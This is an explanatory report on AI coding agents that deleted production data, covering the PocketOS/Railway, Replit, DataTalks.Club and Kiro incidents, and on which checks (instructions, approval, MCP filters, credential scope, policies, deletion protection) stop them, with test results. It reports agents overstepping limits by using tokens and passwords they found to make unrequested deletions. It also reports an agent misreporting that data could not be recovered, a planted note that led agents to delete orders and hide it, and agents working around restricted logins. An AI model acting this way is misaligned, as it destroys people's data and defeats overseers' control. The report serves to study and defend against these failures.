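A more realistic test would use an ordinary company account. Researchers could list the changes made outside the pipeline from the activity log, ask the engineers which ones they meant to keep, and check how many of those changes a scheduled comparison and an account scan had found. The log would miss some changes, but the test would give a detection rate for drift that nobody had staged.

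### How long a change stays unseen

If drift checks run every *T* hours and a change is equally likely to happen at any time, the next check comes up to *T* hours after the change, and *T*/2 hours after it on average. For a daily check, the average is 12 hours. The exposure lasts longer because someone then has to read the alert and fix the problem.

Drift detection may miss a change that someone reverses before the next check. If checks run every *T* hours and the change lasts *d* hours, where *d* is less than *T*, the chance that a check runs during that time is *d*/*T*. For example, a daily check has a 1 in 24 chance of finding a port that is open for one hour.

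| Time between checks | Average wait | Longest wait | Chance of finding a port that is open for one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 4% |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 25% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | About 100% |

These figures assume that every check runs. If a failed deployment prevents one daily check, the gap between checks grows to 48 hours, and drift that occurs in that gap goes undetected for an average of 24 hours. Drift could go undetected indefinitely for the one in five Firefly respondents who had no process for finding it.

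Checking for drift more often reduces exposure, but it doesn't help with an irreversible deletion. If a script deletes a production database that has no backup, an alert one second later is too late to save the data. Restoring the declared state doesn't recover the data either, because Terraform would create a new, empty database with the right name and settings. In one of AWS's examples, an operator accidentally deletes a storage bucket for logs. A drift-aware change set recreates the bucket, but not the logs that were in it.

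### Where detection can replace a gate

Detection can reasonably replace a gate for changes that are easy to reverse and do little harm in the meantime. For example, a cost label can stay missing until the next day's check without causing harm, whereas blocking an urgent repair over it would do more damage.

An open port is a harder case. It takes seconds to close, but an attacker may have used it during the 12 hours before the check, and closing it won't remove someone already inside. Log alerts cut the delay to minutes, which makes them a much better fallback than a daily comparison. It is better still to block the rule that opens the port, on platforms that can do so, such as Azure and Google Cloud.

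A gate checks only proposed changes, so it misses things like a default that the provider altered, a database that predates the pipeline, or a fix that someone forgot to copy into the code. A detector can find these, so a company with a strict gate still needs one, though the detector should find less there.

If a company can't recreate its data, it has to set up protection before a deletion happens. It can withhold the permission to delete, block the request with a policy, require a waiting period before the provider destroys anything, or keep a backup that the same credentials can't delete.

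## Incident reports: AI agents that changed production directly

AI agents with direct credentials have deleted production data in several reported incidents. In the best-documented one, at the software company PocketOS, an agent used a token created for another purpose, and the hosting provider's API deleted the data without the checks its web dashboard applied. The companies involved in these incidents disagree about whether the agent or the access controls failed. Failures in access controls explain most of the damage, but not why an agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete.

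### One API call at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the fullest account from the customer's side, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

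On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment. Crane describes what happened next:

1. The agent came across credentials that didn't match.
2. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
3. It used the token to send Railway a volumeDelete request. A volume is a disk that outlasts the servers attached to it, and this one held the production database.
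4. Railway deleted the volume, and the volume's backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What the token was for, and what it could do

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that point to a service. He didn't know it could also delete volumes, and writes that he would never have stored it if he had known. In his view, every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it gave unlimited control.

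Railway's side of the story comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. He confirms that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He adds that narrower kinds existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes four:

- An account token can do anything the user can do, in every workspace.
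- A workspace token covers one workspace.
- A project token covers one environment within a project.
- An OAuth token, meant for outside applications, has the permissions that the user approves.

Crane was therefore wrong that customers couldn't limit a token to one environment. He was closer to the truth about operations, because the first three kinds limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A narrower token might not have saved the database. If the domains belonged to production services, Crane would have needed a token for the production environment, which could probably also have deleted the production volume.

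After the incident, customers were still asking for tokens limited to specific operations. In dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's forum, a user wanted to give an agent read-only access. The accepted answer was that Railway had no read-only tokens and that the user should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, a written rule like those PocketOS had relied on.

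### What the dashboard required and the API did not

Before the incident, Railway had described its protection against accidental deletion in some detail. According to Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, deleting a volume through the dashboard involved several steps:

1. The dashboard staged the deletion, so that the user could review it before deploying it.
2. The server checked that the user was an administrator. If the user had set up two-factor authentication, they also had to enter a code.
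3. Railway emailed the administrators about the scheduled deletion.
4. It waited 48 hours before destroying anything, and a user could cancel during that time.

The API required only a valid token with enough access. It then deleted the volume immediately.

Whether Railway delayed a deletion depended on the route the request took. Code published in the same post shows a function that deletes a volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay, or if it lacks a user or a staged change. In another forum thread, sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone replying for Railway explained that dashboard deletions had a grace period, while the operation called at PocketOS had none. Railway's check was sensible but covered only one route, and a pipeline policy gate has the same weakness.

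A customer had lost data this way 11 days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer used volumeDelete to delete one of them, which turned out to hold the production data. The post is in the first person and doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes permanently and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, so Railway's staff knew about the gap before the PocketOS incident.

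### Whether PocketOS recovered its data

Early and later reports differ because Railway recovered the data after Crane had published his post. When he wrote it, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss" in an AI-generated summary.

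By Sunday 26 April, Crane had announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the recovery. Abdelwahab writes that the customer had "all their data". The later reports are probably right, since the customer and the provider agree and Crane had harshly criticized Railway the day before.

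Both men say the restoration took 30 minutes from when they made contact, which is consistent with the outage lasting more than 30 hours. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a short reply from him, so the 30 minutes must start from a later conversation.

Railway could restore the database because it kept "disaster backups" at another site, in addition to the backups customers schedule themselves. Abdelwahab explains that the API call also deleted related records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane could not find or restore them himself. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April had asked for any snapshot Railway might have, but the public thread does not show that Railway offered one or that the data was recovered.

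### What Railway changed

Railway now keeps a volume for 48 hours after it is deleted through the API, as it already did for deletions through the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May and gave the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups, and planned to reconsider how it presents the choice of token.

This would have made the PocketOS deletion recoverable, because Crane noticed it within minutes. It would help less with a volume that nobody checks for a week. Railway still warns in its database backup guide that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and advises customers to export separate copies of the database.

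According to Railway's documentation, the command in its command-line tool that deletes a file inside a volume "refuses to run when invoked by an AI agent". The same page lists no such refusal for the command that deletes the whole volume, which asks for confirmation unless it is run with an option that skips the prompt. A refusal in the command-line tool also wouldn't affect an agent that sends a request straight to the API, as the PocketOS agent did.

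Railway recommends that agents use its remote server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens are short-lived. Abdelwahab claims that because the server offers a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". At most, that is true only of requests made through the server, because an agent that can also read files and run commands could still find an old token on the same computer.

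### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent afterward why it had made the deletion. The agent replied with a list of the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as a written confession, and news coverage repeated it widely.

The reply isn't good evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model generates an answer from the conversation so far, which here included the rules, the deletion and a question from an upset user. From that context, the model would be likely to write an apology explaining how the deletion broke the rules, whatever led to the original command. The mistaken guess is a plausible explanation, but nobody has published anything that would confirm it.

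The reply is somewhat better evidence of which instructions the agent had. Crane notes that the rules quoted in the reply are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with his project's own. One rule forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover a request to a hosting provider. The request to the provider is the strongest evidence, since it shows which token the agent used and which volume the agent deleted.

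### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software. The agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives.

Replit had given the agent access to the database as part of the service, so it didn't need to find a credential. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so nothing enforced it. A person working in the same project would apparently have had the same access, but would have known whether they intended to respect the freeze.

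The agent afterwards told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but Replit's rollback feature did restore it. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still available. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

### A terraform destroy at DataTalks.Club

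Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free data engineering courses. In late February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up another website on AWS with Terraform. He had moved to a new computer without copying the state file, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates.

While cleaning these up, the agent started using an older state file that described the production site. It then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource Terraform manages. This removed the course platform, its automatic snapshots and its database, which held about two and a half years of students' work. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his console and restored the database about a day later.

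The agent used Grigorev's AWS credentials, which had permission to delete everything. Terraform asks for confirmation before destroying resources, but a program can supply the answer or skip the question. Grigorev later wrote that letting the agent run Terraform commands for him had removed the last safety layer. A person running the same command would have seen the list of resources first, but might not have read it.

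A pipeline policy gate fits this incident better than any of the others involving agents. The plan for a destroy lists every deletion, so a gate that scores deletions, like the one in the Open Policy Agent tutorial, would very probably have stopped it. But the agent ran Terraform from a laptop, where no gate applied. AWS's deletion protection for databases would also have worked, and Grigorev turned it on afterwards.

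### The AWS disruption linked to Kiro

In December 2025, AWS had a 13-hour disruption that the *Financial Times* linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The newspaper reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro fix a problem, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one region in mainland China.

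Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

The *Financial Times*, citing employees, reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person. If so, the agent bypassed a check that AWS expected people to pass. Amazon later required peer review for access to production, which supports its claim that access was a large part of the problem.

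| Incident | Whose credentials the agent used | Checks that applied to the agent | Checks that would have applied to a person | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The company's account-wide Railway token | Token validity; written rules | In the dashboard, review, administrator rights, a two-factor code if set up and a 48-hour delay; through the API, the same as the agent | Railway restored the data after more than 30 hours |
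| Replit, July 2025 | Database access that came with the service | Written instructions | Apparently no technical check | The rollback feature restored the data |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The owner's AWS credentials | AWS permissions, which allowed the deletion | The same permissions, plus Terraform's question if they didn't skip it | AWS restored the database about a day later |
| Kiro, December 2025 | A role with broader permissions than Amazon expected | The role's permissions; Kiro's request for authorisation, by default | Normally, a second person's approval | The disruption lasted 13 hours |

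### Collections of incidents

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, which suggests that the four incidents above aren't isolated accidents. Cyera sells an AI security platform, which includes Agent Guardian, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents are dangerous.

The value of the 188 cases as evidence depends on how Cyera selected them. A case could be a news story, a forum complaint or an event that Cyera's own products recorded. A broader definition of damage would raise the count, and two reports of the same deletion could count twice unless someone had matched them. Even a perfect list would not give a failure rate because, like the operators' outage reports, it would leave out the work that went well.

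The AI Incident Database is a useful check on individual cases because it doesn't sell security products. Its *Report 7311* (2026) is one of three reports in entry 1469, on PocketOS. The editors use "reportedly" in the title, which is sensible because most coverage repeats one person's post. The database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April, while Report 7311 reproduces a news article that gives "Friday, April 25", although that Friday was the 24th.

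The OWASP GenAI Security Project ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. In the latest edition, "Excessive Agency", which means giving an AI system more permissions, functions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third, according to the security training company SANS. The ranking combines incident data with a community vote, so it partly reflects what practitioners worry about.

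### Other cases in the news

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar accident in July 2026, when an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov presents the loss as a lesson in the harm unrestricted permissions can cause.

Another accident happened on a developer's own computer, so no cloud policy could have prevented it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work only on copies of files. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other locations. The agent's cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored history that could have restored them. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared,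 so it is weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where the provider confirmed what happened.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work, after someone gave it access to a production server. "Production" here may mean television production rather than a live computer system. Either way, if the report is accurate, the agent had direct access to the only usable copy.

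### Did the agent fail, or the access controls?

Each company's explanation suits its interests. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed access settings. Cooper, whose company provided the API, described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token. Crane, a customer who had already contacted lawyers, blamed both Cursor and Railway. These interests don't make any of the explanations wrong, and Cooper's and Crane's accounts of the PocketOS incident agree on most of the facts.

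The access-control reading explains why the damage was so large. Railway would have refused the request if the token had worked only for domains, and Crane could have cancelled the deletion if the API had waited 48 hours. Neither remedy requires anyone to know why the agent sent the request. The same gap could also let a person's mistake cause damage, as shown by the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April and by the human mistakes at GitLab and Atlassian.

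It doesn't explain why the agent sent a request to delete a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. A contractor who hit a credential problem in staging might have asked Crane for help, and would have had less reason to search unrelated files for another token. A forgotten token in a text file is a greater risk when a program can search every file in seconds than when the only users with that access are people, few of whom will open the file. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported in 2026 that agents had acted on real systems without authorisation, and the UK AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour in simulations.

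Amazon argues, fairly, that any tool could have caused the disruption, but this leaves out how often different tools would. As a hypothetical example, suppose an engineer with excessive permissions deletes the wrong environment once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent with the same permissions does so once in 1,000. The agent is then ten times as likely to delete the wrong environment on any given task, even though the access settings are equally bad.

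Railway argues the opposite, that people hesitate before running a bad command while agents go ahead. There is little evidence for this, and the customer on 13 April had time to think but still chose the wrong volume. Abdelwahab adds that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents often make things worse. That may be true, but it made no difference at PocketOS, because the first request did all the damage.

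The two readings also lead to different remedies. If the agent is at fault, the natural remedy is a better model or clearer instructions. Crane was already using one of the strongest models available, with written safety rules, and he concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". The July accident involved a newer model from the same company, which shows that newer models still make mistakes, but one accident can't show whether they make fewer.

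If access is at fault, the response is to change what the API accepts. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message. This would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, but it would also block legitimate automation, such as a pipeline that creates a test database every night and deletes it an hour later. Railway's 48-hour delay disrupts such a pipeline less, because the delete request still succeeds and only the permanent deletion is delayed.

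## Which checks an AI agent with direct credentials would meet

Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, and Railway added a delay. These are two of the six checks that could stop an agent's destructive request, and the pipeline policy gate is not among the six. An agent that can read files and run shell commands can get around several of them. The most dependable checks are those the provider applies at its API or on the database itself, because they depend least on which tool and credential the agent uses.

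Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete unused databases from staging, and the agent picks the production database by mistake. The database runs on AWS RDS, and the agent can run commands on the developer's laptop.

| Check | Who enforces it | What it examines | If the agent uses another credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nobody, since the model may or may not follow them | Whatever the instructions mention | No difference |
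| Approval in the coding tool | The tool, on the developer's laptop | The command, but often not its effects | Still applies to commands run in that tool |
| Filter in the tool server | Whoever runs the server, or the provider | Usually which tool the agent calls | Doesn't apply if the agent calls the API directly |
| Scope of the credential | The provider | Caller, action and some properties of the resource | The other credential's permissions apply instead |
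| API-level policy | The provider, under the organisation's rules | The caller, the resource or both, depending on the platform | Still applies, unless the policy exempts that credential |
| Deletion protection and delay | The provider | A setting on the database | Still applies, unless that credential can turn it off |

### Written instructions to the model

A developer can write "never touch production" in the request or in a rules file that the coding tool loads at the start of each session. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such statements help. They wrote two versions of each of 76 tasks, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised, and gave both to Claude Code. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet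 4.6.

Clear instructions therefore help, but the effect may be smaller than it was in the 76 tasks, which were a hand-picked pilot. In a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

An agent can also lose an instruction partway through its work. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a safety director at Meta whose agent, OpenClaw, deleted her emails even though she had told it to wait for approval. She thought the instruction was lost when the agent summarised a long conversation to save space.

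Other instructions can reach the agent in the data it reads. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, asked agents to summarise support notes. One note contained an instruction for AI assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. On four SQL databases, agents that read the note deleted the orders in 35% to 48% of trials. The models were small, so stronger ones may follow such instructions less often.

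In the example, an instruction to work only in staging wouldn't help, because the agent has mistaken the production database for a staging one.

### Approval in the coding tool

A coding tool can ask the developer to approve each command before running it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts. Most of those commands were presumably fine, but someone who approves nearly every prompt can easily approve one they should have rejected, without reading it.

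Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan. Many developers will therefore have a model reviewing their agent's actions unless they switch to manual approval or to a mode that bypasses permissions altogether. A project's own settings file can't turn on auto mode or the bypass, so a downloaded project can't use that file to remove the approval prompts.

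A human or model reviewer can't always tell from a command what it will do. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked for a database migration command and auto mode allowed it, but the command also dropped three tables. The paper's method first runs a command in a sandbox and reports the effects. In this case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

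The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command, so speed isn't a serious objection. The method would be harder to apply in the example, because a local sandbox has no copy of the AWS account to test a deletion on.

The reviewer has a fair chance of catching a command that names the production database. If the agent instead asks to run a clean-up script it wrote, the name may be inside the script, or the script may look it up while running. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* acknowledges this limit in its consent rule, which can require approval for an exact shell command but can't infer which files the command will delete.

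### Filters in the tool server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts a program, the MCP server, between the agent and the service it uses. The server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. To act, the agent sends a tool's name and the input values. The server makes the API call and returns the result.

The simplest filter is to withhold tools from the agent. The MCP server for the Couchbase database starts in read-only mode and doesn't load tools that can write data, according to Couchbase's *Read-Only Mode* (2026). An agent can't use that server to delete anything until someone changes the setting.

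Azure MCP Server has a read-only mode too, and Microsoft labels which tools are read-only. The server also makes the agent's software ask the user for consent before running tools that handle sensitive data, such as passwords. Microsoft describes this step as protecting secrets, so a deletion won't necessarily trigger it. Most people will run the server on their own computers, because remote hosting was still in preview in the May 2026 version, according to NuGet's *Azure.Mcp 2.0.2* page. There, an agent that can edit files may be able to change the server's settings.

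Google Cloud enforces its filter itself, through its permissions system. A caller needs the MCP Tool User role, according to Google Cloud's *Access control with Identity and Access Management*. Administrators can also add a deny policy that blocks every tool not marked as read-only. In Google Cloud's example, an agent can look up datasets in BigQuery, the company's data warehouse, but can't call the tool that executes SQL. SecurityBrief US describes a finer control that limits an agent's account to specific tools.

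According to Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*, the platform checks these attributes only when evaluating the permission to call MCP tools. This deny policy wouldn't stop a request sent directly to BigQuery's ordinary API, because that request isn't an MCP tool call. The attributes also can't control the MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that manages whole projects.

The managed AWS MCP Server gives agents access to more than 15,000 API operations, using the caller's own credentials and permissions. AWS adds two condition keys to every call from this server and from its managed servers for the container services EKS and ECS. The key aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true for any call that came through a managed server, and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP names the server. AWS introduced the keys because customers wanted different rules for AI actions and for people's direct actions.

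An example policy from AWS denies every action that comes through a managed server. This narrower version denies only the deletion of databases and their snapshots:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "rds:DeleteDB*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

With this statement in force, the developer could still delete a database in the console, but the agent couldn't do so through the managed server. The agent in the example can also run AWS's command-line tool on the laptop, though, and AWS would allow a call from there because it doesn't carry the mark. The same goes for MCP servers that a company runs itself. mcp.directory's *AWS MCP Server Setup Guide (2026)* says that only the local credentials govern what those servers can do. The keys identify the route a call takes, not whether an agent made it, so they have the same weakness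 as the pipeline gate.

An administrator can reverse the condition to deny any call from the agent's own role that didn't come through a managed server. The agent then can't use that role from the command line, but the restriction doesn't cover other credentials on the laptop.

These controls have also changed quickly. Customers could once block the AWS server by denying actions such as aws-mcp:InvokeMcp. AWS now warns that those actions "no longer have any effect", so a company that relied on denying them lost that protection without changing its own policies.

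A filter can check what a request contains as well as which tool it uses. Kaya and colleagues put a denylist, a set of forbidden text patterns, in front of several databases and used a script, not an AI model, to run a collection of typical mistakes. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, the stricter version of the denylist stopped every dropped table and every update with no row filter, but only half of the mass deletions. It never stopped a clean-up meant for staging from running on production, because the command itself was ordinary. The researchers wrote the denylist and the mistakes in the same week, so its successes probably overstate how well it works.

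### Scope of the credentials

If the agent's role can't delete production databases, AWS refuses the request even if the agent has misidentified its target. AWS allows the same request when the agent uses the developer's administrator session. The obvious design is a separate role for the agent that can read widely but change only staging.

A narrow role has to block every operation that could do the damage it is meant to prevent. Kaya and colleagues compared each database's default login with a restricted one, usually based on the vendor's advice. The restricted logins for PostgreSQL and MySQL couldn't drop or empty a whole table but could still delete rows. In a task about freeing disk space, agents that were refused an operation then deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

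Across all the main tasks, the restricted login made almost no difference to the loss of original records on these two systems:

| Database | Trials with original records lost, default login | Restricted login |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |

Valkey, which stores data as keys and values, did much better because most of its losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted login could not run those commands. The researchers chose this measure after seeing their first results, so it is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting a rate.

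Agents also tried to get access they hadn't been given. The researchers had planted an administrator's name and password in an application table. In 106 of 4,032 trials with restricted logins, the password appeared in the agent's results, and the agent used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the agent was making a change to the database's structure that the user had asked for but the restricted login didn't allow. The agent at PocketOS came to use a token meant for something else in the same way, though this behavior may look helpful. In a separate task, agents that lacked permission guessed at administrator names in 127 of 288 trials, but the databases rejected every guess.

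In practice, an agent has the combined permissions of every credential it can read. Assigning it a narrow role does little to restrict it if it runs on a laptop that also holds the developer's administrator keys.

*KedgeFlow* (2026) proposes that the agent hold no production credentials. Instead, the agent asks a separate service for a signed grant, which covers one action on one target with fixed parameters. An agent with a grant to delete an old staging database couldn't use it to delete the production one. The grant counts as used even if the response is lost and nobody knows whether the deletion happened, so the agent can't retry with the same grant. But if the agent mistook the production database for a staging one and requested a grant to delete it, the service would need a rule or a person to catch the error.

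### API-level policy

A service control policy that lets only the pipeline role and the emergency role delete databases would stop the agent in the example, even if it used the developer's administrator session. The policy would also block deletions made with any other credential the agent found for the company's member accounts, except those of the two exempt roles. On Azure, a denyAction rule could protect the database, but on Google Cloud the company would have to rely on permissions.

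*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a small test of a similar setup. Four coding agents were given a rules file, and in some runs an enforced gate was also placed in front of the service they were using. In one run, OpenCode, using a DeepSeek model, tried seven times to call a destructive operation. It used every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup configuration file, and the gate refused each attempt.

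The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. With a neutral instructions file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers are small, and the study's planned tests were all inconclusive. The results still illustrate why a check at the resource is worth having, since changing credentials didn't get the agent past it.

None of these policies applies if the agent connects to the production database and sends a command to drop a table, because the command isn't a control-plane request. The database checks the command only against its own permissions.

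### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

AWS RDS rejects requests to delete a database that has deletion protection on until someone turns the setting off in a separate request. The agent's first attempt would therefore fail with an error explaining why. A careful agent might then check which database it had chosen, but a more persistent one with administrator rights could turn the setting off and repeat the request, unless a policy stopped it from modifying the database.

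Some databases have features similar to Railway's delay. When Kaya and colleagues tested agents on Apache Cassandra, the agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials with default settings. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before dropping or emptying a table, and these snapshots recovered all of the destroyed records. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. The researchers tested recovery within seconds, but a person who noticed the loss after those eight minutes would be too late to recover the table this way.

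A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion, and the agent may not report it. At least 20% of the trials that caused damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before writing its report. An automatic email to an administrator, like the one Railway's dashboard sends, is safer than relying on the agent's report.

In the scripted part of the study, the vendors' minimum backup set-ups reversed every loss of protected records on all four relational databases. On MySQL and MariaDB, however, restoring the backup did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

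The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. In 215 of the 392 trials that ended in permanent loss with default settings, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, stored beside the original. In many of these trials, the agent was obeying a request to remove everything not on a list, and the backup was not on the list.

### Four ways to connect an agent

Which combination of the gate and checks above an agent meets depends on how the company connects it. In the table, the production database is assumed to be in AWS for the first three set-ups and inside the cluster for the fourth. Approval in the coding tool could apply to any of the four set-ups.

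| Set-up | Pipeline policy gate | Other checks before the change | Request to delete the production database | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can only open pull requests | Runs | A colleague's review, the pipeline role's permissions, API-level policy, deletion protection | The plan lists the deletion, and a rule can reject it | A hasty review; other credentials on the agent's computer |
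| Agent uses a developer's administrator session | Doesn't run | API-level policy and deletion protection, if the company has set them up | AWS carries it out unless one of those blocks it | The agent may be able to turn off deletion protection |
| Agent has a narrow role under API-level policy | Doesn't run | The role's permissions, API-level policy, deletion protection | AWS refuses it | Mistakes within what the role allows; other credentials |
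| Agent works in a Kubernetes cluster with admission rules | Doesn't run | The cluster's permissions and admission rules | The cluster refuses it, if the rules cover deletion | Databases outside the cluster; SQL commands |

The pull-request set-up has the most checks, but only if the agent can't merge its own code and has no other way to reach AWS. The agent still chooses the wrong database, but it has to put that choice in a plan, where a policy can reject the deletion and a colleague can read the database's name.

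The administrator session is the easiest to set up, because the agent works in a terminal where the developer has already signed in. Grigorev had a similar setup when his agent destroyed the DataTalks.Club database. The only checks specific to the agent are the written instructions and the tool's approval step.

In the Kubernetes set-up, deleting the database's object doesn't always delete its data. A setting called the reclaim policy determines whether the cluster keeps or destroys the underlying disk, and a company can choose to keep the disks of production databases. An agent that also has AWS credentials could still delete those disks directly.

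### How often agents overstep in tests

Results from controlled tests range from a handful of risky commands in thousands to unauthorised actions in nearly half of all runs. The tests use different tasks and count different things, so their rates can't be averaged. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary operations work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately gave agents vague requests.

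| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 69 kinds of operations task, each worded in 32 ways; five combinations of tool and model; no confirmations | Agents hit the wrong target or did too much in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs |
| Qu and colleagues | 500 everyday coding tasks; four tools and six models; about 7,500 runs | Unauthorised actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, and 5.4% to 27.7% with the other three tools |
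| Gao and colleagues | 12 repair and deployment tasks; 18 combinations of tool and model; full administrator rights | 27 of 16,511 commands flagged |
| Kaya and colleagues | 12 main tasks on nine databases; four small models; default permissions | Permanent loss of protected records in 0% to 15.5% of trials, depending on the database |

Ji and colleagues changed only the wording of the request, keeping the task and its correct solution the same. The request could be vague about what to do, which object to do it to, or how far the consequences would spread. Automatic checks then compared the system before and after. The researchers used real tools where they could and simulated heavier ones such as Kubernetes.

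Vagueness about the target did the most harm. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the request named the exact object, but only 8.6% were when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Warnings about the consequences barely changed how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the effects were contained and 64.0% when a mistake would spread to shared or production systems.

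How often agents exceeded the authorised scope also varied with the kind of system. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks, 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, and 14.4% to 37.6% on the other kinds of task. The researchers' explanation is that a change to routing or capacity settings often affects more than the object the user named.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 55.8% to 67.8% "of runs" crossing a boundary, but that percentage counts only runs in which the agent acted. Agents often stopped without acting, sometimes to ask a question, so the share of all runs is the 27.0% to 46.3% in the table. Ji and colleagues also call their rates a lower bound, which is hard to accept. Only one wording in 32 was fully explicit, and they say that real workplaces have human approval and more context to identify the target, both of which would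 tend to lower the rate.

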